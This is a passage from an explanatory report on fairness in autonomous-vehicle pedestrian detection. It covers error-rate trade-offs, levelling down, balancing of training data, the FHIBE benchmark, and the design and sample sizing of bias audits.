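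A lender might accept a 5-percentage-point tolerance, but it is too loose for a car's miss rate. It could mean that the car fails to detect 50,000 more children for every million who step into the road.

Two other ways to avoid the conflict described by the theorems suit autonomous machines. The first is to calibrate the scores but equalise the error rates of the flags. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar showed that this is possible under certain conditions, according to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*. The planner then works from the scores, so differences in the flags' precision matter less. The second is to predict a quantity, such as where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, instead of a yes or no. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that the impossibility need not extend to such predictions, though similar conflicts return under some conditions.

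### The case against equal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel think the theorems matter less than they seem to, because equal error rates are a poor goal. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone, set by weighing the consequences of acting and of not acting. If preventing a collision is worth 50 slowdowns, a self-driving car should slow for anyone with at least a 2% chance of stepping into its path.

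Error rates will usually differ between groups under this rule, because one group may contain more people whose behaviour is hard to predict. Hedden (2021) gives an example in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. People in two rooms each hold a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and a program predicts heads whenever the label is above 0.5. Room A has 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4. On average, 10 of the 20 coins in each room should land heads. The program misses 1 of those 10 in room A and 4 in room B, yet it treats every coin alike and no other program could be expected to do better. Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers, the program violates all but calibration within groups.

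Forcing false alarm rates to match across groups can do harm. Using the Broward County data behind the COMPAS dispute, Corbett-Davies and Goel supposed that the best threshold for detaining someone was a 25% risk of violent crime. Equal false alarm rates then required a threshold of 17% for one race and 31% for the other. To equalise false alarm rates between adults and children, a car would also have to use different thresholds, for example slowing for an adult with a 2% chance of stepping off the kerb but not for a child with the same chance.

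Equal false alarm rates can result from scores that carry little information. Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately blurred the risk scores of Black defendants by averaging high and low scores together. The false alarm rates of the two races matched only when the blurred scores were barely better than guesswork.

Hellman draws a different conclusion. She argues that precision bears on what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act. She treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false alarms to misses as a reason to suspect biased data or an earlier injustice that the program makes worse, though she does not regard unequal error rates as unfair in themselves. Hedden also accepts that such gaps can be evidence of unfairness.

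Calibration is a weak safeguard on its own, as Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge. If 40% of children step out, a program that gives every child a score of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, but it never flags a child if the threshold is 0.5.

The single-threshold rule also assumes that the risk estimates are accurate and that a mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it. Both assumptions are doubtful on the road. A car may give a child a low score because its camera barely detected the child, and an older person is more likely to be seriously injured at the same impact speed. A sharper camera or a longer look may also reveal what a pedestrian is about to do, whereas a coin's label already contains everything anyone could know about the coin. A gap in miss rates is therefore a good reason to look for a fault that engineers can fix, even if it does not prove unfairness.

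### Why the theorems do not excuse a detector

The conflict does not arise in plain detection, because its false alarms cannot be assigned to an age group. Children therefore have no separate precision or false alarm rate that could conflict with their miss rate.

A detector can therefore miss 5% of children and 5% of adults without contradicting the impossibility theorems. The 20-point gap between the two groups in *Bias Behind the Wheel* has other causes, such as size, darkness or training data, so a carmaker cannot blame it on the theorems. Closing the gap may still increase false alarms. If engineers lower the detection threshold for small figures, the car will detect more children but also mistake more bins for people.

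### Misses against needless braking

Designers of emergency brakes face this choice. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a brake meant to act only when the main driving system has failed to. In trials with something crossing the car's path, it braked needlessly in 799 of 71,497 cases (1.1%) and failed to brake in 8,387 of 34,663 collisions that braking could have avoided (24%). When the danger was a braking vehicle ahead, it failed to brake in only 75 of 140,292 such collisions (0.05%).

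The difference comes partly from the safeguards against false alarms. Once an object has been in view for several scans, the system brakes only on evidence of greater urgency, which a pedestrian 0.4 metres wide provides only when the gap is already small. A rule can therefore work less well for narrow road users than for cars even if it mentions no group.

*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) takes the opposite approach, with a threshold low enough to confirm 99.4% of real obstacles at a precision of 66%. In the evening, street lamps and reflections interfere with the camera and precision falls to 27%, so nearly three in four confirmations are false. Raising the threshold after dark would make the ride smoother, but any extra misses would endanger people who walk at night. The evening test had only 92 cases, too few to show how rare misses are.

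An error count gives the same weight to an error that calls for light braking as to one that calls for an emergency stop. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead weights each error by the braking or steering it would require. In one scene, a false detection that caused only moderate braking got the worst score of any false detection because it lasted for 24 frames. The same approach could improve comparisons between groups. For example, if a car misses adults and children at the same rate, but misses adults mostly at 60 metres and children mostly at 15 metres, the children are in more danger.

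Even late braking is worth a lot. *HABIT* (2025), a benchmark for simulated driving among pedestrians, estimates the chance of serious injury from the impact speed v in metres per second:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3.164 − 0.288v))

The chance is 43% at 10 metres per second and 15% at 5. *HABIT* also reports the share of braking events in which no pedestrian crossed. That share does not measure misses, and a developer could improve it by making the car brake less often for children whose behaviour is hard to predict.

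An autonomous car has more options than a court that must either detain or release a defendant. It can slow gently and early when a hazard is uncertain, and brake hard only when a collision is likely. Slowing gently adds a few seconds to the trip, while an unexpected emergency stop may cause a rear-end crash, so far more false alarms are acceptable for gentle slowing than for hard braking.

### Equal rates, average accuracy and levelling down

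Suppose a car passes 9,500 adults and 500 children, and its maker can choose between three detectors. Detector A has miss rates close to those of Faster R-CNN in *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The other two are invented:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Total missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 475 (5%) | 130 (26%) | 605 | 21 points |
| B | 950 (10%) | 50 (10%) | 1,000 | none |
| C | 2,470 (26%) | 130 (26%) | 2,600 | none |

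B detects 80 more children than A but misses 475 more adults, so choosing between them involves a trade-off. Choosing C over A helps no one, because an engineer could produce C by taking A and discarding adult detections until the detection rates match. By the equal opportunity metric, C is still as fair as B.

Levelling down means closing a gap between groups by serving the better-served group worse. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a cancer-screening program that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Developers can reclassify borderline Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but causes some false alarms. When that would cause too many false alarms, they can close the rest of the gap by reclassifying borderline white patients as low-risk. More white patients then go untreated,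 and no Black patient benefits.

Training software can lower one group's rate to match another's without anyone intending it. A requirement for equal rates does not specify how high the rates should be, so the software searches for the equal rates that give the best overall accuracy. Changing the decisions on doubtful cases in both groups reduces accuracy the least, so one group's rate rises and the other's falls. Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this when they ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data. They also cite a study by Zietlow and colleagues in which most fairness methods for computer vision narrowed the gap between groups by finding fewer true cases in every group. A report that gives only the gap does not show how each group's rate changed.

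Mittelstadt and colleagues consider three defences of levelling down. Someone who values equality above everything can accept it. It can also be a protest, as when Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. And it can be reasonable when the advantage is a scarce resource. For example, moving robotaxis from a rich district to a poor one makes service worse in the rich district, but people in the poor one get the cars.

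Detecting an adult does not use up anything needed to detect a child, so detection is not scarce in that way. A regulator who wants to pressure a carmaker can keep the car off the road until it detects children well enough. This withholds a service from everyone but does not endanger adults.

### Whether the worst-served group should come first

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum standards for every group instead of equality between groups. A developer might require the car to detect at least 90% of people in each group, and could make results worse for one group only if that was necessary to improve them for another. They call this levelling up. It typically reduces overall accuracy more than ordinary equalising does, and someone still has to choose the minimum.

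For safety functions, there is a strong argument for going further and improving detection of the worst-served group first. Pedestrians have not agreed to the risk, and averages give developers little reason to focus on a small group. With detector A, halving the miss rate for children would prevent 65 misses, while cutting the rate for adults from 5% to 4% would prevent 95, so a team that aims only to improve the average will keep working on the detection of adults.

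The worst-group rule can greatly increase harm to everyone else, though. Choosing B over A, as the rule requires, means missing about six more adults for each additional child detected. If each miss were equally likely to cause an injury, B would injure more people. A defender of the rule can answer that the extra missed adults are spread over a large group whose individual risk stays at 10%, whereas A leaves each child with a risk of 26%. Test results can't settle how much weight that answer deserves, because it is a moral question.

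The rule can also fail to choose between detectors. If A and C were the only ones available, they would tie, because both miss 26% of children, the worst-off group, even though C misses almost 2,000 more adults. The rule therefore needs a tie-break, such as choosing the detector with the lower miss rate for the next-worst group.

It also protects only the groups that testers have thought to label. A comparison by age and sex would not have revealed that two of the cars IIHS tested never slowed for a dummy wearing reflective strips.

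Diana and colleagues describe a ceiling on each group's error rate, which avoids most of these problems. A 10% ceiling on misses rules out A and C. Makers would also need a limit on hard, needless braking, or a car could meet the ceiling by stopping for everything. If no detector meets both limits, the car can drive more slowly where children are likely to be, so that passengers lose some time instead of children bearing the risk.

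## What balancing the training data can repair

A detector learns what pedestrians look like from labelled images. If it misses wheelchair users more often than other people, an obvious remedy is to balance the data, which means deliberately setting each group's share of the images instead of accepting whatever the cameras recorded. A developer can choose from at least four targets for these shares, and the targets can differ widely.

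### Four targets that disagree

Suppose a carmaker can afford 10,000 images of pedestrians and sorts them into four groups: adults walking unaided, children, people with a cane or walking frame, and wheelchair users. In the city where its cars will drive, wheelchair users make up 1% of residents but only 0.3% of the people the cars will pass, because high kerbs and broken pavements keep many of them off the streets (the numbers are invented).

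| Target | Images of wheelchair users |
|---|---|
| Equal counts for each group | 2,500 |
| Shares of the population | 100 |
| Shares in the place of use | 30 |
| More data where error or harm is greatest | As many as tests show to be useful |

Matching the training data to the place of use gives the fewest images of people who already stay away because the streets are bad, even though it sounds the most realistic. Using population shares corrects for that but still leaves only 100 images of wheelchair users. Equal counts depend on how the developer defines the groups. Splitting wheelchair users into manual and powered chair users, for example, would raise their total from 2,500 to 4,000.

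The last target suits a safety system best, because a wheelchair user sits low, may be hidden behind a parked car and cannot jump out of the way. It is also the most demanding for the developer, who has to know which groups the detector misses, how badly a missed detection would hurt them, and whether more training images would help.

### Why scarcity raises error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model how a group's error depends on the make-up of the training data:

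error for group g ≈ σ² ÷ n_g^p + τ² ÷ n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the total from all groups. The n_g term shrinks with more examples from the group, while the n term shrinks with more examples from any group, since a detector can also learn what a head or a leg looks like from pictures of adults. The floor, δ, is the error that no amount of such data removes. The constants σ and τ set the size of the two shrinking terms, and p and q set how fast they shrink.

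A simpler version leaves out the shared part and uses a square root:

error = d + 2 ÷ √n

Let d be 0.05 for group A and 0.15 for group B, which is harder to detect, and let n be the number of images of the group in question. With 10,000 images in all, and a street where 90% of people belong to group A, the results are:

| Images of A and B | A's error | B's error | Gap | Average on the street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
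| 9,000 and 1,000 | 7.1% | 21.3% | 14.2 points | 8.53% |
| 8,120 and 1,880 | 7.2% | 19.6% | 12.4 points | 8.46% |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 7.8% | 17.8% | 10 points | 8.83% |
| 280 and 9,720 | 17.0% | 17.0% | none | 16.96% |

Moving from a 90/10 split to an equal one cuts the gap from 14.2 points to 10 and raises A's error from 7.1% to 7.8%. The remaining 10 points equal the difference between the two values of d, so they come from difficulty, not the number of examples. The developer could close the remaining gap by cutting A's share of the data, as in the bottom row, but that would be levelling down, because A's error would more than double while B's would fall by less than a point compared with the equal split.

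The second row gives the lowest average error and nearly doubles B's share. At a 90/10 split, one more image of B lowers B's error 27 times as much as one more image of A lowers A's. B is a ninth as common as A on the street, so the extra image of B still lowers the average error three times as much. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that if groups differ only in size, the allocation that minimises average error gives small groups more than their share of the population. Even a developer who cares only about average error therefore has a reason to over-represent small groups.

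It is uncertain how far this applies to pedestrians, because Rolf and colleagues fitted their model to five datasets, none of them from roads. For small photographs of animals and vehicles, p was 0.47 and 0.54, close to the 0.5 (a square root) used here. For skin lesions, it was 0.20 for older patients and 0.13 for younger ones. Doubling a group's images cuts the part of its error that comes from scarce data by 29% when p is 0.5, but by only 13% when p is 0.20 and 9% when it is 0.13.

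The fitted curves are also too unstable to be relied on for choosing a data mix. In one experiment, the researchers fitted the model to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each of two book genres, then used it to choose the split for a larger collection. On average, the resulting splits gave lower error on the worse-off genre than equal counts or population shares did, without raising overall error. But across ten repeats, the recommended share of one genre in a set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

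### Reweighting and resampling

New images are expensive, so developers often change how training uses the images they already have. With 9,000 images of A and 1,000 of B, they can count every error on B nine times (reweighting), show each image of B nine times as often (oversampling) or discard 8,000 images of A (subsampling).

None of these adds information about B. In the simple formula, subsampling leaves B's error at 21.3% and raises A's to 11.3%, which narrows the gap to 10 points without helping either group. Results can be better in real training, where a small group's errors also count for less in the total being minimized. Reweighting can correct that, but it can't make up for having fewer examples of the group to learn from.

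Wilson and colleagues tried to separate the two effects for skin tone. Their training images held about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people. They trained the same detector with different weights on the darker-skinned group, ten times for each weight, and measured average precision both at the strict overlap threshold of 0.75 and averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95:

| Weight | Averaged: lighter | Averaged: darker | Gap | Strict: lighter | Strict: darker | Gap |
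|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 51.8 | 2.8 | 59.8 | 53.5 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 55.8 | 53.9 | 1.9 | 63.4 | 58.3 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 55.8 | 54.0 | 1.8 | 62.1 | 56.3 | 5.8 |

Reweighting removed about a third of the gap on the averaged measure but little of the gap on the strict measure, even with a weight of 10, which is far more than the difference in group sizes calls for. Results improved for both groups, which is odd if reweighting only shifts emphasis from one group to the other. One possible reason is that weighting some people more heavily also made people in general count for more relative to the background. The darker-skinned test group was too small for differences of one point to mean much.

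The size of the network matters too. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) studies networks large enough to fit their training data almost perfectly. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, it reports a worst-group error of 15.1% for a large network with subsampling and 25.6% for a small one with reweighting, while average error was about 11% for both. Making the network larger improved the worst group's results under subsampling but worsened them under reweighting. A likely explanation is that a large network's training errors on the small group are already close to zero, so multiplying them by nine changes little.

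Elaborate methods may not be worth the extra effort. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that subsampling or reweighting the data did as well for the worst-off group as the best specialised methods of the time, and trained faster.

Reweighting can also move an error from one group to another. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated groups that differed in size and in how common the predicted event was. In some conditions, reweighting reduced the underestimation of risk for one group but created it for another. Underestimation is the dangerous error in software that predicts who will step off a kerb, so a developer who reweights for children should check afterwards that the scores for adults are still calibrated.

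### Rare behaviour in robot data

When a machine learns by imitating people, its training data may underrepresent a behaviour instead of a group. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025) note in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* that driving data consist mostly of ordinary traffic, with few scenes of jaywalking or half-hidden pedestrians. They show that if a behaviour makes up a share ρ of the demonstrations and training ends with an average error L, the error on that behaviour can be as high as L ÷ ρ. For a behaviour that makes up 2% of the data, that is 50 times the average.

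Researchers tested the effect of unbalanced training data on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. The balanced set had 21 demonstrations for each position. In each unbalanced set, one position had 9 and the others had 27, so the total stayed at 63. In a second task, the arm had to open a drawer or move a slider, and the training set had either 15 demonstrations of each or 10 of one and 20 of the other. In all five unbalanced cases, the arm succeeded significantly less often at the position or action with fewer demonstrations.

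Equal weights improved the results, but Parekh and colleagues argue that they are the wrong goal when tasks differ in difficulty. Throwing a ball at a moving target takes more precision and practice than dropping it into a large bin. They propose estimating the best performance the robot could reach on each behaviour, then giving more weight to the behaviours that are furthest from that level. This requires a good estimate, because if the estimate for one behaviour is unrealistically high, training concentrates on it and neglects the rest.

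Temperature sampling is a compromise between natural and equal shares. It typically raises each share to a power below one before drawing examples, so a power of one half turns a 90/10 split into 75/25. *Using Temperature Sampling to Effectively Train Robot Learning Policies on Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) reports that its version improved task success in simulation, including for large pretrained robot models. Both studies balance tasks, not people, so they support the idea that scarce data harms learning but don't show how much of any gap between groups of pedestrians is due to scarcity.

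### Groups that gain nothing from a larger share

Most developers now take a network that someone else has trained on a vast general collection and fine-tune it on their own data. In that setting, a group's share of the fine-tuning data sometimes makes no difference. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, varied one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, keeping the total fixed. They did this for many groupings of chest X-rays, skin lesions, online comments and handwritten digits.

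A chest X-ray model performed equally well on older patients whether it was fine-tuned only on such patients or on none of them, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had never trained on that source. Neither a group's scarcity in the training data nor poor initial results for that group reliably predicted whether adding more of its data would help. For example, patients with support devices made up less than a fifth of the earlier training data, but adding more of them did not improve results for that group.

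Alloula and colleagues suggest that the effect of balancing the data depends on how the pretrained network represents the groups. The network turns each image into a long list of numbers. If the lists for two groups overlap, whatever the network learns from one group applies to the other, but if they lie far apart, each group needs its own examples. They found that the further apart the groups were, the more sensitive the network was to each group's share of the training data, though their proof covers only the case in which developers retrain the network's last layer.

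A carmaker could use this before spending money on new images, by running a few hundred pictures of each group through the network and measuring how far apart the groups' representations are. Extra data might matter more for wheelchair users than for groups defined by skin tone, because a wheelchair changes a person's whole outline. Nobody has tested that prediction on road scenes using this study's method.

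### What equal counts leave out

A network trained on equal numbers of men and women can still learn to link objects with gender. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained networks to name the objects in photographs of people. They then trained a second program to predict, from a network's outputs alone, whether the photograph showed a man or a woman. For comparison, they also had the program predict gender from the true labels, after adding random errors to make the labels only as accurate as the network. Any difference in accuracy between the two sets of predictions comes from links that the network itself added.

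| Photographs | Correct guesses from network | Correct guesses from labels | Added by network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,225 of men, 6,601 of women | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 points |
| 3,078 of each, balanced for every object | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 points |

Balancing weakened the overall link from 70.5% to 63.2%, where chance is 50%, but it did not reduce the part that the network added. It also discarded almost three-quarters of the images, and the network's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of objects found, fell from 53.8 to 42.9. On a second dataset, of people's activities, the added part was 20.5 points before balancing and 21.6 after.

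Wang and colleagues attribute the bias that remains after balancing to unlabelled features. In a set with equal numbers of men and women cooking, children may still appear in many of the cooking scenes, so a network can learn to associate children with cooking. Because children appear with women more often than with men across the whole collection, the network will then report cooking too often for women. Training the network to hide gender from a second program that tries to detect it reduced the network's amplification of gender bias by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

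Something similar could happen on the road. If most of the children in a dataset stand outside a school in daylight, a detector may learn to rely on railings and sunshine, and adding more pictures from the same place will not help it find a child on a dark lane. Counting children and adults would also not reveal differences in pose, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that stance and concealed limbs had large effects on detection.

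Labels can also undo the benefits of balancing. When an annotator misses a child in a training image, the software learns to treat that part of the image as background. Even correct labels may follow different rules in different datasets. In COCO, a general photograph collection on which many detectors are first trained, the box around a person usually leaves out an umbrella or suitcase, whereas Wilson and colleagues found that boxes in their driving images often include them. Similarly, a detector that learned to box only the person in a wheelchair will score badly against labels that include the chair, however many examples it was trained on.

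More images also cannot supply information that the camera never recorded. If a dark coat at night leaves the same pixels as the road behind it, ten thousand such images will not make the person visible. A heat-sensing camera might detect the person, because it does not depend on visible light. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) explores using such cameras at traffic lights.

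Associations in a pretrained network are harder to correct by balancing data, because the developer who fine-tunes the network did not choose its original training data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* examines a web collection of captioned images, with more than 276 million boxes around people. Men and people whom the labelling software classified as Black or Middle Eastern appeared disproportionately with crime-related and negative content. How often words and genders occurred together in the data predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion.

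CLIP is the kind of model that chose faces for "criminal" in the robot-arm experiment by Hundt and colleagues. Adding more photographs of Black men would not correct a link between Black men and "criminal" if the new photographs had the same captions. The remaining 30% to 40% also suggests that cleaning up direct pairings would not remove all of the bias.

### Finding, staging and generating the missing people

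Targeted data collection can work, according to Rolf and colleagues, who cite facial-recognition companies that gathered extra data after a 2018 audit exposed their errors on some groups. The companies often improved overall accuracy in the process. But Rolf and colleagues warn that seeking out particular groups can subject them to surveillance or bypass their consent. A firm that films outside a rehabilitation clinic to find wheelchair users would raise both problems.

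Public data on such pedestrians are scarce. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) describes a search that turned up only one public dataset with labels for older people, children and wheelchair users together. (It also states that PIE lacks labels for these groups, which overlooks PIE's age labels.)

One answer is to stage the scenes, as Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) did for *PMMA*. They filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes and labelled more than 28,000 frames. The frames come from 35 minutes of video shot on a single day in one Montreal car park. Successive frames are almost identical, so in the allocation model they are worth far fewer than 28,000 independent photographs. The volunteers were graduate students, none of whom used a mobility aid in daily life.

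After training on these images, the detector YOLOX reached an average precision of 72.2 for people propelling their own wheelchairs, 44.1 for people without an aid and 8.8 for cane users. Wheelchair users seem easy to recognise with enough training images, which suggests that the main problem for them is a shortage of such images. Canes are thin, and the detectors confused cane users with other pedestrians, so more images alone may not fix that. A car that makes this mistake still detects a person, but it misses a sign that they may need longer to cross. Liu and colleagues tested on frames from the same car park and day as the training images, so performance on a real street could be much worse.

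Developers can create synthetic images without filming anyone. *WheelPose* (2024) describes software that generates moving wheelchair users to train programs that locate the body's joints. Testing uses a separate set of real wheelchair users. The software was meant to supplement scarce real data and to let wheelchair users guide what it generates. Without their guidance, the figures may move only the way a programmer imagines wheelchair users move.

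According to *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2025), several studies have found that models trained only on synthetic data do much worse on real scenes. The paper proposes inserting virtual pedestrians into real street images and using a second network to match the lighting. But if all the wheelchair users in a dataset are virtual, a detector may learn to recognise the rendering instead of the person. Adding other virtual adults to the same scenes would guard against that, but the detector would still have to be tested on real wheelchair users to show whether it worked.

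### Balanced for training or balanced for testing

The mix of groups in a training set affects what a detector learns, while the mix in the test set, which can be different, affects what an evaluator sees. In the allocation example, the detector trained on equal counts has errors of 7.8% for A and 17.8% for B. Its average error is 12.8% on a test set with equal counts and 8.8% on one that matches the street. Equal counts in a test set help evaluators measure each group's error with about the same precision, but the average then no longer describes an ordinary day's driving.

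Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels mattered most for choosing between trained models and much less during training. A developer who can label only some images by group should therefore start with the images used to compare trained models.

The most careful recent attempt at a balanced test set is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE, from Sony's research arm. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) present it in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who gave informed consent and reported their own age, ancestry and pronouns, so annotators did not have to guess these details. The median payment to the people pictured was 12 times the local minimum wage. The researchers compared FHIBE with 27 earlier datasets, seven of which their creators had withdrawn.

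Collecting images with consent on these terms is expensive. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) report in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that collection cost about $308,500, and that quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost another $450,000. The total is roughly $74 an image, not counting the work of 25 staff. At $30 an image for collection alone, collecting images of the 2,500 wheelchair users in the equal-counts target would cost about $75,000.

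Even with that money, Sony did not get the roughly equal numbers it had asked for across 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry. The crowdsourcing companies it used recruited too few older people and too few people with lighter skin. Nearly 45% of the images come from Africa and 4% from Europe. Dividing the images more finely, by age group, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin tone, gives 1,234 groups, and half of them have nine images or fewer.

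People in the images can withdraw consent at any time, and Sony then removes their pictures and tells users to delete the old version. But Sony cannot recall software that others have already built with those pictures. Hutiri and Hoag also list deepfakes and unauthorised sale among the risks that participants had to accept.

FHIBE's terms forbid training on it, except to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias, so a carmaker cannot simply add the images to its training set. Its protections also limit what researchers can test with it. It includes no children and no adults whom Sony considered vulnerable, and it reports disability only as a total, so outsiders cannot calculate a miss rate for wheelchair users. Participants supplied pictures of themselves, taken with ordinary cameras and phones and mostly in focus, so the images do not show people as they would appear to a car approaching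 in the rain.

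## How a bias audit is carried out

To find out whether a delivery robot misses some pedestrians more often than others, someone has to test it on people like those it will meet, because FHIBE cannot show this. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, divide such an audit into five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They borrowed from the aerospace, medical device and finance industries, and they describe the work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

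### Scope, groups and limits

Auditors first define exactly which machine they are testing and where it operates. For example, a hypothetical robot travels on city pavements at 1.8 metres per second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It needs about 2.5 metres and 2.3 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it covers another 3.2 metres in that time. The auditors therefore count a person as missed if the robot has not detected them by the time they are 6 metres away. Each encounter counts as one detection or one miss, however many camera frames it lasts.

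The auditors also write down the software version, the districts, the hours and the weather. If they can film only in the centre at midday, their results apply only to the people who are there then.

Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in this stage, because developers often cannot see their own assumptions. For example, a wheelchair user might point out that a robot can detect her but still stop in front of the only dropped kerb and leave her stuck in the road. Miss rates do not measure this problem, so the company would have to widen the audit or record that it had left the problem out.

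During mapping, the auditors find out who built what and begin a failure modes and effects analysis. This is a list, common in aerospace, of what could go wrong, whom it would harm and how badly. For the robot, one entry might be that a parked bicycle hides a small child from the low-mounted camera, so the robot does not brake. Even products that seem harmless can have such entries. Raji and colleagues imagine a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, and point out that it would work badly for some autistic people and for people from cultures where smiling in photographs is less usual.

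The auditors then choose a metric and its limits, in this case the miss rate, with a ceiling for every group and a maximum gap of 2 percentage points between any group and adults who walk unaided. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, suggest that auditors might base the tolerated gap on the inequality that existed before the new system, but this is a weak basis if the old system was bad.

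It matters that auditors decide how to measure a gap before they see any results. Otherwise, with two ways to divide ages, three confidence thresholds, two overlap thresholds and two rules for half-hidden people, they could calculate the same gap in 24 ways and report the smallest.

### Documents and test encounters

Artifact collection means gathering records of how the company built the robot, such as descriptions of the training data and earlier test results. Raji and colleagues warn that such documents are often scattered or missing, and that auditors may have to make the engineers write them. The records help auditors decide where to look. In the photo-booth example, the training data seem fairly balanced by gender, at 58% female, but 78% of the people are 45 or younger.

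The test encounters can come from the street or from a staged course. Street recordings show real clothes, crowds and weather, but they contain few wheelchair users, and the auditors don't know people's ages. On a staged course, volunteers can report their own age and disability and walk past the robot at set distances and light levels, but they may not move as they normally would because they know a robot is coming. It makes sense to use both, with street recordings for the overall rates and the staged course for rare groups.

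The auditors need a record of everyone who was present, made without the robot's detector. For tests on the street, people can make this record by watching the full video and marking each pedestrian. None of the test encounters should come from the recordings used to train the robot.

### Who counts as a child

Annotators who label street video have to guess. Assigning two of them to each image, as Li et al. did, shows how often they disagree, though the usual measure, the percentage of labels that match, can overstate their agreement. If two annotators each label 100 of 1,000 pedestrians as children, they might agree on 900 of the 1,000, but most of those 900 are obvious adults. They agree on only 50 children and disagree about 100 other people. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance (82% here), is 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

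Wrong labels can hide a gap between groups, especially when one group is small. A robot might miss 30% of 100 children and 10% of 900 adults. If annotators mislabel a tenth of each group, the people labelled "child" are 90 children and 90 adults, and the robot misses 20% of them. It still misses about 10% of the people labelled "adult", so the measured gap is about half the real one.

That example assumes that labelling errors are independent of detection errors, but both are more likely in the dark. Auditors should therefore report a separate miss rate for people marked "can't tell" instead of dropping them.

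To compare results by skin tone, auditors have to choose a scale. Wilson and colleagues used the Fitzpatrick scale, whose six types are based on how readily skin burns or tans, which can't be seen in a photograph. *FACET* used ten steps of visible tone. Finer steps capture more variation but give annotators more to disagree about, and most audits have to merge them into bands anyway. Whether step 4 counts as light or medium can change the measured gap between groups, so auditors should fix the cut-offs in advance. Street lamps also make tone harder to label, because the same face may look two steps darker under one lamp than under the next.

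Auditors can avoid much of this by asking volunteers to report their own details and measuring the volunteers' skin tone in constant light, within legal limits on collecting sensitive data. Using software to estimate these traits is cheaper but, as with FairYield, the result then applies to people the software classifies as old or dark-skinned.

### How many people a test needs

Singh and colleagues give a general formula for the size of a fairness audit. For two groups of equal size, when every case is a real pedestrian and the question is whether any gap exists, the number needed in each group is

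n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true miss rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, meaning that if there is no gap, the auditors have a 5% chance of reporting one. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a gap that does exist. For miss rates of 12% and 10%, n is 7.85 × 0.1956 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,840 people in each group.

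| Miss rate for adults | Miss rate for the other group | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,840 |
| 10% | 11% | 14,750 |

Halving the gap between groups roughly quadruples the number of test examples needed to detect it. A few hundred children were therefore enough to reveal a 20-point gap in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, whereas most studies of skin tone are too small to show whether a difference of a point or two is real.

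Some audits need larger samples. Auditors would need about 15,400 people per group to show that a true gap of 2 points exceeds a tolerance of 1 point. In an audit of software that predicts who will step off the kerb, only people who do step off count towards the miss rate. If one in five people steps off, the auditors would have to film 19,200 people per group to get 3,840 usable cases.

The formula is also valid only for independent cases, and frames of the same person are not independent. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per person and ρ is the correlation between them. If 128 people are filmed for 30 frames each and ρ is 0.5, the 3,840 frames are equivalent to only about 250 independent cases. A company that reports its results "on 3,840 images" may therefore have tested very few people.

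### Ninety-six cells

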